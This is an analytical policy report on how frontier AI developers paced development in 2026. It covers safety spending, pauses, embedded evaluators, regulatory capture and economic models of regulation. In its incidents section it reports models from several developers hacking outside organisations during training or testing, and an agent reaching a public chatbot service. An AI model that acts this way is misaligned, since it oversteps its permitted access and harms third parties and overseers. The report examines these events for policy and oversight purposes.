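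No frontier developer appears to publish its total safety budget, the share of its staff who work on safety, or comparable figures over several years. None seems to report safety work that improves the product separately from tests for rare catastrophes. That breakdown would be the most useful, because competition is most likely to make developers cut the tests that customers never notice.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a standard form of disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every computing job with its chip-hours, purpose, user and model, then publish the share of compute that goes to each use. In their example, a company that is not pacing uses 66% of its compute for capability research, while one that is pacing uses 20% for capability research and 51% to serve customers. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but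 that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size could hide most changes in a safety share as small as Anthropic's, though it would hardly hide a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%.

Spending figures also don't show what the money achieves. Anthropic's monitoring figures are slightly more informative. Business Today reports that in August 2026, Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that its research and engineering agents made, and that about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. These low numbers could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss problems.

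### The incidents

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In early August, Meta reported that its Muse model had got into another company's systems during a security test by an outside firm. On 18 September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

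Four developers had the same kind of accident, so the cause was probably not one careless team. Any balancing loop that depends on incidents can work only after other developers learn about them. Google's accident could not make its rivals more careful until it became public four months later, and Google disclosed it only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Employees reacted first, when staff at several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in the last week of July. It warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The statement asked the US government to support an international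 effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but it committed nobody to slowing down, so they could do so without changing their plans. It is useful mainly as evidence that senior people at rival companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, were willing to say the same thing in public.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 18 August, four weeks after it linked its models to the Hugging Face attack. It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

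The hack was only part of the reason for the pause. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (2026) that on 7 August, internal tests of the unreleased Astra model had left OpenAI unable to rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. The lasting result of the pause was a new monitoring system, which OpenAI designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and to stop a training run if staff don't react. The company said it would not pass the cost on to customers, although it was still making a loss.

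In September, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much broader pause, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models. Three days later, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. By the end of November, OpenAI was describing the training pause in the past tense and saying that it had set the company back competitively, though it did not say by how much.

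The changes that followed affect the company's internal use of models as well as its launches. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release, and that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. If a model failed the internal review, staff would not be able to use it to build the next one. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, so enforcement remains largely inside the company, under a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

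### Anthropic's slower response

iXBT reported in August that Anthropic had said it would not pause, pointing to a safety report of 186 pages. On 31 August, Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on preventing harm was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow the improvement of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The essay set no date for Anthropic itself to slow down.

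That came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. The steps he announced are unusually specific, as Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes them:

- Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
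- It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users.
- It would experiment with a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier could help improve the capabilities of later models.
- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

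Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and that smaller research projects would continue in the meantime, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one while it finished testing.

Moving 100 people from capability work to safety work directly shifts resources to safety, but outsiders can't calculate the share of staff working on safety without knowing how many people worked on each before. Some of the security work also has a commercial use, because the restricted clusters that make a dangerous model harder to steal also protect the techniques that give Anthropic its lead.

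If a developer produces a new generation every six months and the 14-day wait adds fully to that cycle, it lengthens the cycle by only about 8%. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider would lengthen it by a third to a half. Safety and security researchers may use the model during the wait, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, so they would have Anthropic's best model two weeks before the researchers working on its successor do.

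### What the delays cost

| Step and date in 2026 | Duration | Known cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced 18 August) | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | About 20% more compute for monitored work | Anthropic reportedly declined to pause, then paused some environments |
| Anthropic pauses riskier environments (announced 31 August) | Several weeks | None stated | OpenAI had already paused some training |
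| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (by 25 September) | Apparently over by the end of November | A "competitive cost", with no figure | No immediate match by Anthropic's main training programme |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Still its example of a held-back model on 18 November | Postponed sales, with no figure | Anthropic also postponed some general releases |
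| Anthropic delays pre-training (30 November) | At least six weeks | More than 100 staff moved, and a later model | OpenAI proposed common limits |

Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading US companies. If a developer leads by three months, six weeks is almost half its lead. Research has also sped up, so a delay now means more lost progress. If METR is right that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

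Anthropic, at least, could afford the delay. If the delay pushed back its whole growth path by six weeks, and revenue grew by 10% a quarter from its third-quarter level, the company would lose about $3.7 billion over a year, or 1.5% of its cash after the share sale. This estimate uses the method applied earlier to a one-quarter delay. The loss could be larger if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there.

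The timing fits two explanations. Money from the listing may have made it easier to wait, as Amodei had said it would. Or Anthropic may have preferred not to announce a delay while investors were deciding what to pay for its shares. There is no direct evidence for the second explanation, and the company had already called publicly for a slower industry in September. Still, announcing a delay before the sale would have cost Anthropic more, and so would have been a more convincing sign of restraint.

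### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a month after the tests that had alarmed it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. On 9 November, while preparing to sell its shares, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding, reasoning and image understanding, IANS reports.

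Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay, so it was almost finished when he wrote the essay, and its launch is little evidence of whether Anthropic had slowed its research. Amodei also didn't promise to stop. According to KTVU, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But every release raises revenue and makes rivals more afraid of falling behind, so a company that slows its training while launching everything in its pipeline weakens its own case for restraint.

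METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is more troubling for that case. Amodei had called for a slowdown in an essay while the researchers were still working, and they found that development was speeding up. Too little time had passed for their data to show what the essay changed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that, according to METR, the pace could accelerate further by default (Chan and Huamani). If it does, a six-week delay may offset only part of the acceleration.

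Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind Amodei's essays in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi). Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and market forces push others to adopt them. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to do this, which encourages its rivals to race for capability too. He thinks even the best safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

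Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, hiring creates a reinforcing loop that raises safety investment, even among developers whose customers don't ask for it. The evidence is his own account, though, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

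### How far the balancing loop worked

Incidents create a balancing loop only if they make developers more cautious and that caution makes further incidents less likely. OpenAI's conduct supports the first link. It slowed training after the July hack and again after the September incident, citing safety both times. These slowdowns contradict Tan's claim that warning disasters will not slow a race.

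Growing capability also explains some of this restraint. Astra's test results contributed to the August pause, and they would have worried OpenAI even if nobody had hacked Hugging Face. The first reason Amodei gave for wanting a slower pace was that AI had suddenly accelerated since the summer. He also said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the November delay. If that is accurate, Anthropic's largest step was a precaution against future models, and OpenAI's pauses are the only clear cases of an accident causing restraint.

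The evidence for the second link is much weaker. The September incident happened only weeks after OpenAI had tightened its controls, but better monitoring also finds incidents that a company would previously have missed. Suppose a developer has 30 incidents a quarter and detects 30% of them, then improves its safeguards and monitoring so that it has 20 and detects 60%. Its reported incidents rise from 9 to 12, although its models have become safer. A useful record would give incidents per million agent runs and estimate how many the monitors miss.

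Rivals responded only partly to each other. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Hassabis all expressed support after the September essay. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Industry leaders agreed less on the pace of AI development. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted them to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

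A few hours after Anthropic announced its November delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for common safety standards. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed set levels of capability. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that such standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI cites its own pause as an example, saying it had to make that decision without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

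That complaint describes the problem of unseen capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's models. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at different times and for different reasons, with no shared way to measure what the other was doing. Neither could be sure that its restraint would achieve anything beyond losing it a few weeks. The pauses may still have helped, since each company used the time to improve its safeguards, but they were too short and too poorly matched to show that restraint can be self-sustaining.

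### Where more safety compute could come from

Most of these steps slowed capability research. A developer can also take compute for safety from its customers, and Gan compares this with taking it from capability research. Gan models one developer over the same period as the three-developer race described earlier, which again lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer, whose compute doubles every six months, gives 50% of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

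Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model:

Hazard rate = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up for every month in which a model of a given capability exists. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however quickly the developer makes it. With a safety share of s, the knowledge gained per month is:

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/5%))

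The first ½ stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from models already deployed. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% makes learning 36% faster. After 18 months, the hazard rate at the same capability and speed is 43% lower than with a 5% share.

Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's main comparison, each percentage point of compute taken from research delays the end of the period by about three days and cuts cumulative hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

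In that comparison, a point taken from research still causes customers a 68% larger loss than a point taken from them directly. The loss is larger because the developer no longer needs capability research once the period ends and can give that compute to customers, so a delay makes them wait for a large improvement in service. If customers couldn't use the freed compute, a point taken from research would cause the smaller loss.

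The table shows what the developer can achieve by cutting customers' services by up to 11.5% over the period, or about two months' worth.

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability gain, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

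Early safety spending works better because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less service, because compute is scarcer and models are weaker at the start.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the last rule lowers it to 14% instead of 51%. In both cases the rule cuts cumulative hazard by just under half, from 0.29 to 0.15 when the chance starts at 25% and from 1.39 to 0.71 when it starts at 75%.

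That cut depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan sets the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, but its 40% was for a regime in which developers must demonstrate safety, and Gan chose to treat that regime as a pause. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. The percentages therefore follow from one set of judgements, and the benefit would be smaller if safety research were less productive than Gan assumes.

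The model also uses a 12-month limit on any delay in place of a rival that reacts, and it assumes that the developer can tell safety research from capability research. Of the unknowns Gan tests, the largest loss comes from not knowing whether safety work also speeds up capability, the same overlap that makes Anthropic's 6% hard to interpret.

The best source of compute can change quickly. If capability research takes more than 64% of the total and other assumptions are unchanged, it becomes a better source than customers, however much compute customers could use later. By Gan's reading of the prospectus, at least 62% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Those uses include free users and Claude's work inside the company, so the research share may still be below 64%. If it is above 64%, Anthropic should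 slow capability research before taking more compute from customers, whom it already can't fully serve.

Anthropic's November delay is a step in that direction, but postponing a training run gives safety research more compute only if the freed chips are used for safety experiments. They could equally go to the smaller research projects that continued, or to paying customers. Repeating the July measurement during the delay would show whether Anthropic had moved compute to safety along with the staff.

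## How developers influence the bodies that oversee them

Outsiders can learn whether Anthropic's delay moved computing power to safety only by asking Anthropic. Regulators, public institutes and independent evaluators all rely on developers to some degree, and commercial growth can make them rely on developers more. A richer developer has more valuable secrets, pays higher salaries, can spend more on politics and matters more to the economy. If this weakens outside checks, the developer meets less resistance the next time it shortens a test, and oversight becomes weaker as a balancing loop. In the extreme case, which economists call regulatory capture, a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

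### Access and information

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of this dependence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. The more AI accelerates a company's research, the more its methods are worth to rivals, and the less it will want outsiders to publish about the acceleration. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

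An evaluator that needs a developer's permission has a reason to soften its criticism, but at least one has still criticized a developer publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included that a survey cited in the report had too small a sample and provided little information about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any of its other evaluators. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, although outsiders can't see any criticism that evaluators leave out.

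Public authorities depend less on developers' goodwill because they can sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would not show a visiting researcher, but it usually starts after the harm has occurred.

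### The evaluators promised in September

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access matters. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

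Six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows the terms of four arrangements across the two companies.

| Evaluator | Status | What it can see | What it can publish |
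|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff in place by 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing part of the August risk report | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
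| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; no start date announced | Material for agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Its own report, with nothing on internal-only models |

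OpenAI also agreed to assessments by METR, which will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. ITPro reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. The nonprofit research lab Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied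 that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for a race between developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, rivals can hold each other to a slower pace only if they quickly learn what the others have developed internally. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Anthropic and Google won't see them. The committee can act on the findings, while Transluce can complain to the committee and to OpenAI's executives but has no power under its published terms to hold back a model.

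Apollo Research also faces limits on what it can learn from OpenAI's staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also bar Apollo from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI against rumours, but they are poorly suited to uncovering problems that managers don't want to discuss.

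OpenAI's staff may be wary of talking to outside evaluators. In October, the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what information the three had shared, but even a justified dismissal could make other employees keep quiet.

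### Who pays the evaluators

Most of the nonprofit evaluators avoid taking money from the companies they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the compute. METR says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though developers give it access and tokens (units of model use). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit but about what Anthropic took in every nine hours at its third-quarter rate.

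Anthropic pays one evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the managers who run the joint business may still prefer a favorable report.

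Evaluators that take no fee are less dependent on developers, but they still need access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and an organisation that exists only to study frontier models can't do much if no developer gives it access. Reuters reported that both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open during the talks, which suggests that well-known evaluators have some bargaining power. They probably had more in the autumn of 2026 than they will in a quiet year, because both companies had just made public promises and needed credible partners.

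### Hiring and pay

Developers and their overseers recruit from the same small group of people. In 2025, the ordinary pay scale for US federal employees went up to $195,200, while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing has since made such shares much easier to sell. A public institute can offer influence and a sense of public service, but it will struggle to keep an expert whom a developer wants to hire.

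For example, when the two researchers OpenAI dismissed co-wrote the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025, Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both had moved to OpenAI by the following year, and their former employers had to replace them. If their account of the dismissals is right, they kept talking to evaluators after the move, so such hires can also bring some of the culture of oversight into a company.

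A developer can also try to buy an entire organisation that evaluates it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The purchase would have made an outside evaluator part of the company it evaluates. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which can limit how quickly people move between evaluators and developers but don't close the pay gap between them.

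### Campaign money and the argument about rival countries

Developers and their leaders now finance political groups with opposing aims. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees opposed to strict AI regulation, had more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

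This spending gives the industry more say over which rules politicians consider, though not all of it pushes for weaker rules. A legislator who wants to regulate developers may have to choose between different developers' proposals. Nobody has shown that either group's money changed a particular vote on AI.

Developers also have political influence because of their industry's economic importance. CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to impede an industry that drives the economy and the stock market. As the industry grows, a strict rule could cost voters and investors more, so a government may hesitate to impose one even without lobbying.

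The argument about rival countries makes this hesitation easier to defend. According to this argument, a rule slows only the developers it binds, so a country that regulates its own companies loses the lead to one that doesn't. The argument's strength depends on how long the delay is compared with the lead. A September 2026 Mozilla report estimated that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A single 14-day wait would use up about a ninth of a four-month lead. If every new generation lost another 14 days and the rivals never slowed, the lead would be gone after nine generations. It would last longer if the rivals learn partly by copying American models, since a slower leader would give them less to copy.

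The argument also depends on the assumption that foreign developers ignore safety. Tom's Hardware mentions a Reuters report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up an alignment team. Having an alignment or safety team is weak evidence of what a developer will do under pressure, whether the developer is ByteDance or an American company.

Developers apply the national security argument selectively. OpenAI reportedly supports a bill in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, argues that American technology companies can invoke national security for policies that also serve their commercial interests. American developers can use fear of China to justify both looser rules for themselves and tighter restrictions on their Chinese rivals, and they benefit from both.

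### How regulators learn to stop looking

Governments could try to get around these problems by paying private regulators to compete with each other. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model such a market and show that the way the government pays can ruin it. The steps are:

1. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection. In the main example, investing costs it 1 and lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. A regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody.
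2. The AI companies see what the regulator has chosen and then decide whether to develop safely.
3. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one.
4. The government pays the regulator under one of two schemes. A bounty is a payment for each unsafe company it catches. A vigilance reward goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company.

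The companies compete as in Han and colleagues' earlier race model. Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but exposes it to a 60% risk of disaster. With a prize worth 100 per round of safe development, a safe company facing a safe rival earns 49. If it drops its precautions, it earns 60 under a regulator that has not invested and about 44 under one that has. Companies therefore have an incentive to take precautions only when a capable regulator is monitoring them.

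The regulator's profit depends on how the companies respond. The table sets both the bounty and the vigilance reward at 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, it doesn't | Vigilance reward, it invests | Vigilance reward, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

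Bounties fail because good detection deters the unsafe behaviour that regulators are paid to catch. When a regulator invests, companies act safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 3, a regulator would gain 0.8 by investing while companies remained unsafe, but it would lose 1 as soon as they noticed and changed their behaviour. If careless regulators sometimes caught a company by luck, a larger bounty would also make carelessness more profitable.

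The vigilance reward pays for deterrence itself. When companies respond to the regulator's choice, a regulator that invests keeps the 1.2 and earns 0.2 after costs, while a careless one loses the reward. Investment pays if:

Reward > cost of investing / (1 − q²)

Here q is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. It is squared because two companies race, and the regulator keeps its reward only if it catches both. If q is zero, the reward must exceed 1. If a careless regulator caught half the unsafe companies, the reward would have to exceed 1.33.

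Bova and colleagues then let 50 regulators and 50 companies imitate their most successful peers. With bounties, companies behave as if there were no regulators. With vigilance rewards, many regulators invest in the dilemma zone, where companies would develop unsafely even though safe development is better for them as a group. The last row of the table shows why some regulators still don't invest. Once companies are in the habit of developing safely, a regulator that stops investing raises its profit from 0.20 to 1.20, and unsafe development can then return unnoticed.

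A much larger reward, above 2.78 in the example, would keep regulators investing even against companies that are always unsafe. Regulators would then also punish risk-taking that benefits society, but Bova and colleagues consider this a minor concern if disasters greatly harm outsiders.

The model leaves out two important problems. The government may struggle to hire the experts it needs to find out which regulators missed something, and companies may capture regulators. In the example, vigilance leaves a regulator only 0.2 better off, while a company that alone escaped scrutiny would gain 11 against a safe rival, so the company could easily outbid the government. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies' rewards might outweigh the government's, and that a captured regulator could be worse than none because it gives false reassurance. They think a company would find it harder to win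 over many private regulators than a single public one.

The embedded evaluators of 2026 work under neither scheme, since no government pays them to be vigilant or takes money back when they miss a fault. They depend mostly on their reputation, and Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system works like a bounty if it rewards regulators mainly for catching misconduct. A funder who judged METR by the number of scandals it uncovered would give it less money after a year with few scandals, even if METR's work had prevented them. Bova and colleagues also expect companies to pay more to regulators they believe will be lenient, which is a risk wherever developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

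### Why developers support regulation

Anthropic has asked governments for more oversight of companies like itself. The Decoder reports that it backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants qualified third parties to run mandatory tests and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

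Critics suspect that such rules would protect the leading developers from cheaper rivals. Open-weight models cost less to run, and customers can use them without a subscription. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls for pacing came at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices. Von Thun warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Neither thinks the developers' fears are fake. Open-weight models are also a real concern, since anyone can remove the training that makes them refuse harmful requests and redistribute the modified model.

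Developers may also support rules out of self-interest because the rules relieve competitive pressure, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which UChicago Harris summarises. A firm can gain from this relief even if the rules drive nobody out of the market. In Choi and colleagues' model of a race to the bottom, for example, a rule that made both firms wait would leave both better off.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when a rule burdens one developer more than its rivals. Suppose a rule lowers developer A's payoff by 8 and developer B's by 3, while the slower race raises each payoff by 10. A gains 2 overall and B gains 7. A should support the rule if it wants relief from the race, but oppose it if it wants an advantage over B, because B would gain 5 more.

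Fixed costs usually favour large companies. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a startup with sales of $100 million. A developer that wanted to keep small competitors out would therefore resist exemptions for them. Amodei cites the California and New York laws as sparing smaller companies, because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's support for those laws is evidence against its wanting to exclude startups, although startups dispute that the threshold frees them from the burden. Its support is weaker evidence of its attitude to large rivals.

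Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests is harder to classify. Tests for automated AI research would probably affect Anthropic more than most companies, since Claude already leads about a quarter of its research and development work. But a power to withdraw dangerous models favours companies that keep their models on their own servers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so an agency might refuse to approve it. OpenAI's support for chip restrictions fits the critics' explanation better, because the restrictions hurt its Chinese competitors and do little harm to OpenAI, though a developer worried only about security might support them too.

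Ojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and after Anthropic took the lead. A company that wanted rules only to protect its lead would have started later. Loke could still be right to suspect the urgency of the recent calls for regulation, because cheap competitors threaten a company whether it is first or second.

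A developer's private lobbying would reveal more about its motives than its public statements would. If legislators amended a bill to require an outside review before any internal use of a frontier model, but exempted open-weight models below the frontier, most of the burden would fall on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of them kept lobbying for the amended bill, it would be hard to accuse that company of seeking protection from competitors.

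## When regulation raises safety and when it backfires

A safety rule can make products less safe if it binds the wrong company or sets the standard too low. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can happen in a model where two companies work on the same product in turn. Other models suggest that penalties can stop development that was worth its risk, and that safety audits can leave developers racing as fast as before. The rules governments had adopted by December 2026 avoid some of these problems, but none limits how fast a developer works.

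### A weak standard on specialists

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a general developer invests in a model's safety first. A specialist, such as a company that turns the model into an assistant for hospitals, then adds more safety work and sells the product. The two share the revenue, and each pays for its own work. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and the cost of each company's contribution rises with its square. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

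General developer = ½ × final safety − (own contribution)²

Specialist = ½ × final safety − (own contribution)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the market already provides. If the general developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to do all the work itself or leave the market. It complies, because doing all the work still earns it 0.005. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, since it receives half the revenue and pays no costs. Without the rule, contributing nothing would have earned it only 0.125, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25. The rule guarantees that the specialist will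 do the work if the general developer doesn't, so the general developer contributes nothing and safety falls to 0.49.

A lower standard can do more damage. The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules, keeping the equal split.

| Minimum standard | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
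| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
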